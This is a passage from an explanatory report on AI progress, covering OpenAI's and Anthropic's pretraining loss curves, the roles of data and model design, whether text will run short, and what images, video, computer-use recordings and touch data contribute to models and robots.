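gw favours a less dramatic explanation, in which OpenAI solved its training problems, applied its accumulated improvements, and then used computing power that had been available for some time. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for further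 runs, especially if they overlapped.

If gw is right, OpenAI's methods could have made the line steeper before 2026, and OpenAI can't sustain the slope it has had since. The long-run trend would lie somewhere between the two slopes. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the line fell by an average of a little under 0.06 a year. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the figures should make people more confident that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

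The two rates have very different implications for Pachocki's forecast. OpenAI's internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If the loss fell by 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 early in 2027, but at 0.022 a year, not until 2028. Nine months of data are not enough to choose between the two rates.

### How reliable the figures are

Part of the acceleration could also come from how it was measured. Toby Ord, who had argued that returns from RL diminish quickly, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of test code.

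Even a small test set can allow precise comparisons between models, because every model predicts the same text and a difficult passage raises all their losses. For example, if the test contained 100,000 tokens and the difference between two models' losses varied by about 1 from token to token, the random error in the average difference would be about 0.003. The real error would be larger, since neighbouring tokens are not independent, but it would have to be many times larger to account for a fall of 0.15.

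The sample may be unrepresentative, which is harder to rule out. One company's code may use some programming languages and habits more than others, and a change in training data could improve a model's predictions of such code without improving its predictions of other text. If earlier models wrote some of the code, later ones might also predict it better because they had trained on similar output.

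OpenAI also changed its tokenizer and may not have corrected for this. GPT-4o used a larger list of tokens than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a larger list usually splits the same text into fewer tokens. If a program took 5% fewer tokens but the model still needed the same total number of bits to encode it, the loss per token would rise by about 5%, from 0.91 to 0.96. The switch may therefore have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It happened in 2024, so it can't explain the faster fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

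The most serious objection to using loss as a measure of ability is that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, while the models improved enormously. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of this progress came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, except in the case of GPT-4.5, which was larger. Ability therefore doesn't simply follow loss, but lower loss may still help, since GPT-4.5 outscored GPT-4o without long reasoning. A better predictor may give later training more to work with, even if later training can also greatly improve ability without one.

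### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own text and units. So although Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's, its models don't necessarily predict better, and we can't convert its losses to perplexity as we did OpenAI's.

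The table combines losses and capability scores that 机器之心 reports for models from June 2024 to November 2026. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
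| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Over the whole period, scores rose as loss fell, but not at a fixed rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more than 10 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no change in loss. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 while loss fell by 0.002, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 while loss fell by 0.011. The rate also varied among OpenAI's models. For every 0.01 that loss fell, the score rose by about 3.6 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 but by about 1.9 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, even though OpenAI had presumably improved its RL as well.

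Any acceleration is also smaller in Anthropic's figures. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1, the company's first model, in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.020 a year. It fell roughly twice as fast, at about 0.043 a year, between Mythos Preview and the internal model of November.

Combining internal and released models exaggerates the change, because an internal model appears on the chart before the public gets one as good. In September, for example, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with a loss of 0.243 when it already had an internal model with a loss of 0.231. METR's fit for OpenAI avoids this problem by leaving out the internal model. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss probably did fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.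 This supports gw's explanation, since a company without a two-year delay would have less catching up to do.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development, as Pachocki had proposed. Loss misses what RL adds, a limit on pretraining might push developers towards heavier RL on smaller models, and developers can easily make loss worse on purpose. They can change how quickly the updates shrink at the end of training, add a second training goal, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Any of these can raise the measured loss without weakening the model that customers eventually use.

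The last drawback matters even if nobody sets a limit. Two models with different losses may be equally good starting points for later training, because part of the difference in loss comes from choices that have little to do with what the models have learned. A gap as small as the 0.002 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may mean very little.

### Why loss and capability scores disagree

Loss and capability scores also accelerated at different times. In 2024, when the loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast as before, as nostalgebraist observed. In 2026 the loss began falling several times faster, but neither that index nor METR's capability index shows a change in trend at that point.

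Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December in a research note that was less thoroughly reviewed than METR's reports. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, as well as in how well they predict. If two base models have the same loss, the model that makes better use of a long chain of thought will do better on benchmarks. Neither index limits how much a model can write, so either kind of improvement raises its score, and OpenAI's models have relied on the two in different proportions over time.

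Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capability index rises by 13 points every year. In one year, better use of long reasoning might supply 12 points and better prediction 1. Two years later, each might supply about half. The index would keep rising at the same pace even though the loss had begun to fall much faster. This explanation requires gains from reasoning to slow down just as prediction speeds up, and the note doesn't prove that this happened.

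Other evidence fits the idea that loss measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki says that chain of thought does not lower a model's perplexity. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has also found that its models can do more tasks without chain of thought as their loss falls. This finding is the most direct sign in these records that better prediction makes a model more capable, because the models do these tasks without the long reasoning that RL encourages.

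If the METR researchers are right, a test that allowed only short answers should therefore show a break in 2026. In the nearest existing comparison, which covers an earlier period, Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL had not focused on such conditions. The gains from RL seem to have carried over only partly to a setting that developers had not trained for.

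Part of the disagreement may come from the scales used. Whoever builds a capability index has to decide how much harder one benchmark is than another, so 10 points at the top need not represent the same improvement as 10 points at the bottom. Equal drops in loss can also represent different improvements, such as learning punctuation or learning to follow an argument. A trend can therefore look steady on one scale and accelerate on another, even when both measurements are correct.

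### What better data contributes

A lower loss on a fixed text shows that prediction has improved but not why. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better training text from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text.

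They compared models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, rather than by loss, because loss unfairly favors a model trained on text that resembles the test text. They found that better data raised scores as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computing power would, and better models as much as a 3.7-fold increase. A developer who kept the 2019 recipe but switched to 2025 data could therefore reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. The two effects were mostly independent, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they multiply fully, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years.

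The data had changed in size and quality. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers used trained classifiers to keep the pages most likely to improve a model. People had written nearly all of the text in both cases. The experiment therefore suggests that, at least at this scale, what a model imitates matters more than the network's design.

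The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than the 10²⁶ that McCandlish mentioned. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models. Poor text uses up a small network's limited capacity, while a large network can absorb almost everything and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, and models trained that way do worse than models trained on a larger, more mixed collection.

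The 3.7-fold figure probably understates the value of better models for a similar reason. Many design improvements made large training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or fitting the calculation into memory, without making small runs more efficient. Experiments with small models can't measure this benefit.

### If human text runs short

If data has driven so much of the progress, a shortage of it would be a serious problem. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, people debated this in 2023 and early 2024, when most expected untapped sources to last for one or two more generations of models. Ilya Sutskever later said that pretraining "as we know it" would "unquestionably end". The losses of 2026 show that pretraining was still improving two years later, but not how much of the text behind that improvement came from people.

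Under the DeepMind formula, limiting the training text to 1.4 trillion tokens adds 0.163 to the loss, however large the network becomes. A network ten times the size of Chinchilla would have a loss of about 1.89 if trained on the same text, compared with 1.81 if the text grew tenfold too. Even an infinitely large network could not get below 1.85 without more text. Developers could still lower that limit by choosing better text or helping the network learn more from each page, but Patel and Han point out that curating a fixed collection can help only so much.

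Developers already widely use synthetic data, which is text written by models. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can replace human text without harming performance, but they say they have no particular reason to think it can't. If it can't, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall. If it can, progress might speed up, because finding better data is work that AI systems could do themselves. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that a system could train many small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that worked best.

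In Ruan and colleagues' experiment, a small model learned more mathematics from the reconstructed thoughts than from a much larger amount of ordinary web text, which gives some reason for optimism. But a stronger model wrote those thoughts. As more training text comes from models that have been through RL, a falling loss will increasingly measure how well one AI system predicts another, and it will become harder to tell how much of the resulting ability came from imitating people.

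## What images and video add to text

If human text runs short, developers can train models on images and video. Yann LeCun thinks they should do so anyway, because no amount of text captures enough of the world to produce human-level intelligence. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a start-up called AMI.

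### LeCun's sum

LeCun argues that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI, because a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model is trained on. He restated this argument, his best known, in an interview that the Chinese technology site IT Home covered on 30 November 2026. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second to the brain, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes.

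The calculation shows only that a small child has seen about as many bytes as a large model has read. LeCun's conclusion also requires assuming that bytes measure how much there is to learn, and that intelligence depends on something in the visual bytes that text lacks.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, almost all of it repetition. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, carries only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, four years of waking life come to 72 megabytes. This figure measures behaviour rather than learning, but it shows how much estimates of a child's data depend on what one counts.

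LeCun has answered that repetition is useful, since a network can learn without labels only if some parts of the data help it predict others. He is right, but this means the number of bytes doesn't measure how much a network can learn from the data, since random static can take up as many bytes as a film and a network would learn nothing from it.

People blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data and can still become mathematicians or judges, which is evidence that intelligence doesn't need such data. Blind children also learn to talk from an ordinary amount of speech, so vision can't be the main reason children need so many fewer words than language models do. In the 1980s, Landau and Gleitman found that blind children even used visual words sensibly. When they asked one blind girl to "look up", she kept her head still and reached upwards. She still had touch, hearing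 and control of her movements, though, so her case isn't evidence that intelligence can develop without a body.

LeCun's calculation also stops at age four, when a child can't yet do research. Much of what separates a physicist from a small child comes later, through language.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller made a more philosophical case against text-only training in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They call the marks and sounds of a language its form, and define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argue that a system that receives only form has no way to learn what speakers intend by it.

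In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one speaker. It handles small talk well. Then the other speaker describes a newly invented coconut catapult and asks for comments, and later asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail at both requests because it has never connected the words for coconuts or bears with actual coconuts or bears.

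"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) imagines an octopus that learns language only by intercepting messages between two islanders, one of whom then asks for help against a bear. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear message and got useless advice. A current chatbot would do much better, but this doesn't refute the paper's argument that meaning can't be learned from text alone, because the web contains far more about bears than two islanders would ever send, and current chatbots have also trained on images and rewards.

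The argument's weaker point is its claim that text is pure form. Bender and Koller accept that a collection of computer programs may include tests pairing inputs with correct outputs, and that a suitable learner could use these to work out what the code means. Ordinary text contains many similar clues, such as tables of measurements or a recipe followed by complaints about the result. The small networks trained on game records and taxi routes also reconstructed part of a world they had never observed.

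Experiments suggest that text carries some information about how colours and directions relate to one another. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared language models' representations of colour words with a colour space designed to match human vision. The two were significantly similar, especially for warm colours, although the models had been trained only on text. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) then tested whether a text-only model could connect direction words to something outside language. They gave GPT-3 a few small grids with the position of an object labelled "left" or "up", and asked it to label others, including positions whose names had not appeared in the examples. The largest version often succeeded. It could also do the task when the researchers rotated all the directions together, which changed what each word referred to but preserved the relations between the words. It did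 worse when they assigned the words at random.

GPT-3 had evidently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to map them onto a grid. If that holds more widely, a model may need some perceptual data to connect its words to what they refer to, but far less than 100 terabytes.

### How models learn from images and video

Many models use images without learning to predict them. A network turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers and places these lists among the text tokens, but the training loss measures only how well the model predicts text. The model learns to use the image to predict its caption, and the loss does not reward it for learning about details that no text mentions.

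Other models do predict the picture. Some match each patch to the nearest entry in a fixed list of visual tokens and then predict those tokens one by one, as if they were words. Most image and video generators instead use diffusion, which trains a network to remove noise. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, give a common version. Training mixes a clean image z₀ with random noise ε:

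zₜ = (1 − t)ε + t z₀

The network receives the mixture zₜ and has to output z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. Take a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.2. At t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.3 and the right output is 1.0, so an output of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01. To generate a new image, a program starts from pure noise and moves in the direction the network gives, a small step at a time.

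LeCun objects to predicting pixels because most of their detail is unpredictable and unimportant. Nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a network trained to predict this will use much of its capacity on leaves. He prefers to hide part of a video and train the network to predict abstract features of the hidden part, which a second network computes. The two networks could make the prediction trivial by giving every video the same features, so training has to prevent that, usually by making the second network a slowly updated copy of the one that processes the visible part.

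V-JEPA, which Meta trained in this way, did well on a test adapted from research with infants. Garrido and colleagues (2025) showed it pairs of videos, one of which broke a physical law, for instance when an object vanished behind a screen, and compared its prediction error on the two. On one set of pairs, the error was higher for the impossible video 98% of the time, while a model that predicted pixels and several multimodal language models stayed close to chance. V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, was trained on more than a million hours of video. Given video of people cooking, it included the correct next action in its top five predictions about 40% of the time. However, on IntPhys 2, a harder set of physics videos that Meta released in 2025, most of the models tested were at chance, while people were almost always right. These tests measure perception and short-term prediction, so they don't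 show whether predicting features leads to the kind of reasoning that research requires.

### Video generators as reasoners

A language model can work through a problem in writing before it answers, and a video generator might do the same by generating frames. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested this with Google's Veo 3. They gave it a starting image and an instruction, such as a maze and a request to slide the red circle to the green one, and checked the video it produced. Across 62 kinds of task, from detecting edges to solving simple sudokus, Veo 3 often succeeded at tasks its developers had not trained it to do.

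Given ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, Veo 3 found a legal path at least once 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text, but worse on nine-by-nine mazes. Visual analogies were harder for Veo 3, which could continue a pattern in which an object changed colour or size, but scored below the one in three expected by chance when the object had to be rotated or reflected.

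Some of these successes may be the work of a language model, which rewrites each user's prompt before Veo receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved the sudokus, but they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone. Veo was "not trained to do" mazes only in the sense that nobody set the task as a goal. It may have seen some in training, since the web contains plenty of animated mazes.

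In a later test, *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (February 2026), even the strongest video model performed far below humans. On its successor, *VBVR-Pro* (August 2026), the commercial generator Kling VIDEO 3.0 scored 0.392 out of 1. A version of the open model Wan2.2 trained on the earlier suite's puzzles scored 0.517, and an image generator trained on the new suite scored 0.638. If training on similar puzzles can put an open model ahead of a commercial one, the commercial model's general training has given it only part of what the puzzles require.

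By November, video models could also learn from examples in a prompt, an ability that language models gained with GPT-3. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented colour change that no model could have been trained on. The new red value is 255 minus the old blue, green stays the same, and the new blue is the old red plus 128, starting again from zero after 255. For example, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 50 and 30 becomes 225, 50 and 72. Given only a written description of this rule, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 made errors about as large as if it had left the picture unchanged. A single example reduced the errors in 31 of 32 prompt formats, and four examples reduced them further in 28.

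Examples helped less reliably with reasoning. On 50 puzzles from *VBVR-Pro*, five examples lowered the error so little that the change could have been chance. On some other tasks, performance improved with the first one to three examples and then got worse. The models sometimes blended elements of several examples into one scene, and when the examples shared a single frame with the problem, each extra example left fewer pixels for the problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues also report that specialised models still beat both generators they tested. Video models seem to be developing as language models did, but several years later, and no result so far shows a video model doing intellectual work that a language model can't.

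### Effects on reasoning in text

If LeCun is right that text lacks something essential, models that also train on images or video should reason better, even about questions asked in words. The effects so far are small and mostly limited to spatial problems.

Tong and colleagues trained models on 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or together with about as many tokens of visual data. Adding video without captions made the model very slightly better at predicting ordinary web text. Adding captioned images made it slightly worse, probably because captions are unlike other writing. The main benefit was to image generation, which consistently improved when text was added to a fixed amount of visual data. The researchers also found that vision needs much more data than language does, so more video might have effects that this experiment could not detect.

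Adding images to text training seems to improve spatial reasoning, though average scores can hide the gain. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and added up to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. The average score on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed, but the models got better at finding their way through mazes and maps described purely in words, and larger models improved more.

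The added data included captions as well as images, so either could have caused the improvement. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated their effects by training pairs of models on identical text in the same order, with every image replaced by blank padding for one model in each pair. The loss on pure text differed by 0.006% on average. On spatial questions posed in words, the largest model scored 44.25% when trained with images and 39.87% when trained without them. The difference was greatest in planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order, where the model must track an arrangement as it changes.

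This is good evidence that seeing images can help a model reason about text, although Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, and the benefit varied irregularly with model size. The benefit was also modest. Without any images, the spatial score rose from 15% for the smallest model to 40% for the largest, so text supplied most of the ability. The largest model used only 3 billion parameters at a time, and the images were still pictures that it never had to predict, so the experiment doesn't test LeCun's proposal.

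Training on video can also reduce the harm that visual training sometimes does to a model's other skills. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on raw video before teaching it to answer questions about images. The video stage raised its scores on video tests by 2.9 points on average. Learning to answer image questions lowered the model's score on school mathematics by 23.5 points without the video stage and by 18.6 points with it. Even with the video stage, the model ended up worse at mathematics than it began, probably because the last stage contained no text-only examples.

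### The actions that video leaves out

A model that predicted video perfectly would still not be able to carry out the actions shown, because video doesn't record the commands that produced them. A video of someone using a computer shows a window closing, but not whether the person clicked a button or pressed a key. Behaviour cloning needs those commands as training data. Text supplies them, because each token is both a record of what the writer did and the action a model must produce to imitate it.

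OpenAI found a way round this in 2022, using the video game Minecraft. Players had put a huge number of recordings online, none of which listed their keypresses or mouse movements. OpenAI paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while it recorded their commands along with the screen. It used this data to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that looks at a video and works out which command the player gave at each moment:

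p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

Here aₜ is the command at time t and o₁ to o_T are all the frames of the clip, including those after t. A network that plays the game has a harder task, because it has only the frames so far:

p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The inverse dynamics model only has to infer the player's action from what happens on screen, which is easier than choosing what to do. If a block breaks in the next few frames, the player was holding down the attack button. The model therefore needs much less labelled data than one that learns to play. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about $2,000 worth of contractors' play would have been enough to train it.

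OpenAI then ran the inverse dynamics model on 70,000 hours of online video and trained a second network to imitate the inferred commands. This network learned to cut down trees, turn the logs into planks and build a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 1,000 commands in a row. After further training on recordings of people building houses, it also made stone tools, but only if it had first learned from the largest amount of online video.

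The last stage used reinforcement learning to teach the network to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes people more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 commands. The network that started from imitation learned to make the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, while one that started from random play earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs.

This result is unusually clear support for the foundation claim, because OpenAI ran the same RL with and without imitation, and only the combination worked. The reward also included human knowledge, because the designers gave credit for each item on the way to the pickaxe. As with Byrnes's 20-step problem, RL could reinforce success at shorter tasks long before the first complete success.

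Researchers have since found ways to use even fewer labels. Google DeepMind's Genie (2024) learned from videos of platform games with no record of the players' commands. It assigned one of eight codes to the change between neighbouring frames, and the codes came to stand for consistent moves, such as jumping or going left. Researchers can then use a small labelled sample to match the codes to real buttons.

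Another option is to learn what actions do and then search for a good one. Tong and colleagues trained a model to predict a robot's next view from the previous four views and a movement command written as text. To reach a goal, a program used the model to predict where many sequences of commands would lead, and favoured those whose final view looked most like the target view. Only about 1% of the model's 200 billion training tokens needed to come from labelled robot journeys, and adding ordinary video helped more than adding journeys. This approach does not copy anyone's decisions, but somebody still has to supply the goal.

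### Learning to use a computer

The Minecraft researchers named ordinary computer use as a natural next step because it also uses a keyboard and mouse, and people have published many screen recordings. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) applied the method to 39,000 YouTube tutorial videos and extracted 1.5 million steps with inferred clicks and keystrokes. Training a model on these steps before its other training raised its success rate on a set of real desktop tasks from 9.3% to 15.8%. In February 2026, the company Standard Intelligence described FDM-1, a model trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings that an inverse dynamics model had labelled.

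Inferred clicks still don't show why the person clicked. Someone in a tutorial may open a menu because of an email they read before the recording began, much as the expert in the earlier example opened a box because they knew where the prize was. *OpenCUA* (2025) tried to supply the missing reasons. It recorded people's commands during about 22,600 computer tasks, then had a language model write a plausible thought behind each step. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the result completed 34.8% of the same kind of desktop tasks. This model was larger than the one trained on YouTube videos, so the recorded commands and added reasoning explain only part of the difference in their scores.

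Agents from the leading companies score much higher than this, but they also learn from their own attempts at computer tasks through reinforcement learning, so their success is weak evidence about how much an agent can learn from recordings alone.

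## Why fine motor control may need other data

Using a computer takes only clicks and keystrokes, and software can log all of them. Threading a needle is harder to record. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they squeeze the thread, what the fingertips feel when the thread catches on the rim of the eye, or how much torque (turning force) each joint applies. If the thread starts to slip, a person's grip tightens within about a tenth of a second. The video shows the tightening, but not the sensation that caused it or when that sensation occurred. A system that imitates the video therefore lacks both the commands the person's brain sent and part of what the person sensed. A robot also has a different body, so even a perfect record of those commands would not specify how its motors should move.

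### The importance of touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that robots can't become dexterous by watching people, because human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object beginning to slip, and sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force. Brooks describes a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

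Brooks also explains why earlier successes of machine learning may not carry over to fine motor control. Engineers had long ago found ways to record speech and pictures while preserving what a distant person needed to understand them, and writing does the same for language. Networks could learn from these records, but nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.

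Experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra confirm that touch can matter a great deal. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had the model operate a simulated robot on five tasks that involve delicate contact, such as inserting an HDMI plug. It succeeded 14% of the time with camera images alone, 16% with touch readings alone, and 50% with camera images and the measured forces written as text. Raw images from the touch sensors raised success only to 30%, so the model also needed the information in a form it could use.

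### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, for example, but couldn't outline every cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s.

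Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for up to a billion years, and evolution has made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so it may seem hard only because people have not yet evolved to do it well.

The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the pattern on a fair sample of tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but researchers concentrate on tasks where people and machines differ. This makes it look as if tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. The essay also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became good at recognising objects.

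How long ago a skill evolved is a poor guide to when machines will acquire it. Vision is ancient, yet machines mastered much of it long before they could fold laundry. They also handled language badly, even though it is a recent skill, until they could train on enormous amounts of text. Both advances came when developers had enough data and computing power. A simpler explanation for much of today's gap between machines' reasoning and their motor control is that people have written down a vast amount of reasoning and recorded almost nothing of what their hands feel and do. Evolution may still matter by giving animals a head start that robots lack. A foal can walk within hours of birth, so it can't have learned everything about walking from experience.

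### From language model to robot controller

Most current robot models are vision-language-action models. To make one, developers take a model pretrained on images and text and add a second network, the action head, which outputs motor commands. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from a DeepSeek model with 552 billion parameters. The DeepSeek model processes the camera images and an instruction but generates no text. The action head uses the model's internal activity and the robot's current position to produce a sequence of 16 or 30 commands. In one set of tests, the robot carried out eight commands before using new camera images.

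The action head learns to remove noise from recorded sequences of commands, as image generators learn to remove it from pixels. This helps when people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, a network trained to output a single best guess may average the two paths and hit the cup, while a network that starts from random noise can produce either path.

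The recordings usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. For each demonstration, *RoboCasa365* (2026), a collection of simulated household tasks, stores the instruction, images from three cameras, the position of the robot and its gripper, and the commands sent to the robot. Teleoperation therefore supplies the actions that ordinary video lacks, in a form that suits the robot's body. Training a robot to imitate these actions is behaviour cloning, so small errors can compound.

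Teleoperation still captures little about touch. Operators usually can't feel much of what the robot touches, and Generalist, a robotics company, says this makes their movements slower and less fluid. Brooks quotes a colleague's estimate that robots trained this way are precise to within one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold towels but far too imprecise to thread a needle.

Some developers add reinforcement learning after imitation. Generalist used it, among other methods, to make its GEN-1 model faster than the people who demonstrated the tasks. GEN-1 can fold a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier robot models took about 34.

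### What the leading systems can do

Robot models have improved quickly, though success rates from different companies are hard to compare because each chooses its own tasks. Physical Intelligence trained its 2025 model π0.5 on web data and several kinds of robot data, including about 400 hours from the type of mobile robot it used for testing. The model succeeded 83% of the time on tasks similar to those in its training data. NVIDIA used synthetic data to teach its GR00T N1.5 model 12 kinds of action that its teleoperated demonstrations didn't cover. The model succeeded at them 38.3% of the time, compared with 13.1% for its predecessor.

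In April 2026, Generalist reported much higher success rates for GEN-1. The model first trained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from devices that people wore during everyday activities, with no robot data. It then needed about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
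| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns shows how much pretraining on human activity helped. The further gain from GEN-0 to GEN-1 came from more data and better methods, including RL. Generalist says that GEN-1 fell short of 99% on some of the tasks it tried.

By August, a robot could attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% average success on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and zips, with the demonstration included in the model's prompt. Brief training on five minutes of data raised this to 83%. That training changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and Generalist suggests it slightly rearranged knowledge the model already had. This explanation resembles the elicitation claim, but the model had learned from records of physical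 movement instead of text or ordinary video.

Unfamiliar surroundings still cause many failures. The largest model that Yu and colleagues tested succeeded more than 96% of the time on two sets of simulated tabletop tasks, but averaged 45.1% when the objects or surroundings changed. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence offered customers its latest models along with a service for fine-tuning them on data from their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The same month, the company Figure announced a model intended to carry skills over to unfamiliar homes and objects (Fox, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, 2026).

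Experts disagree about how soon robots will overcome these problems. Scientific American quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as calling them "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Six months later, Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

### How much physical data there is

Language models have far more training data than robots do. LeCun estimates that a large language model is trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text. At 250 words a minute, or about 20,000 tokens an hour, a person would need 1 to 1.5 billion hours to read it all. That is 2,000 to 3,000 times as long as Generalist's 500,000 hours of recordings, and about three million times as long as the 400 hours from π0.5's mobile robots.

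The size of the gap depends on the unit counted. GEN-1.5 issues 100 commands a second. At that rate, 500,000 hours would contain 180 billion commands, only about 140 times fewer than there are text tokens. But a hand barely moves in a hundredth of a second, so most commands would be almost the same as the one before.

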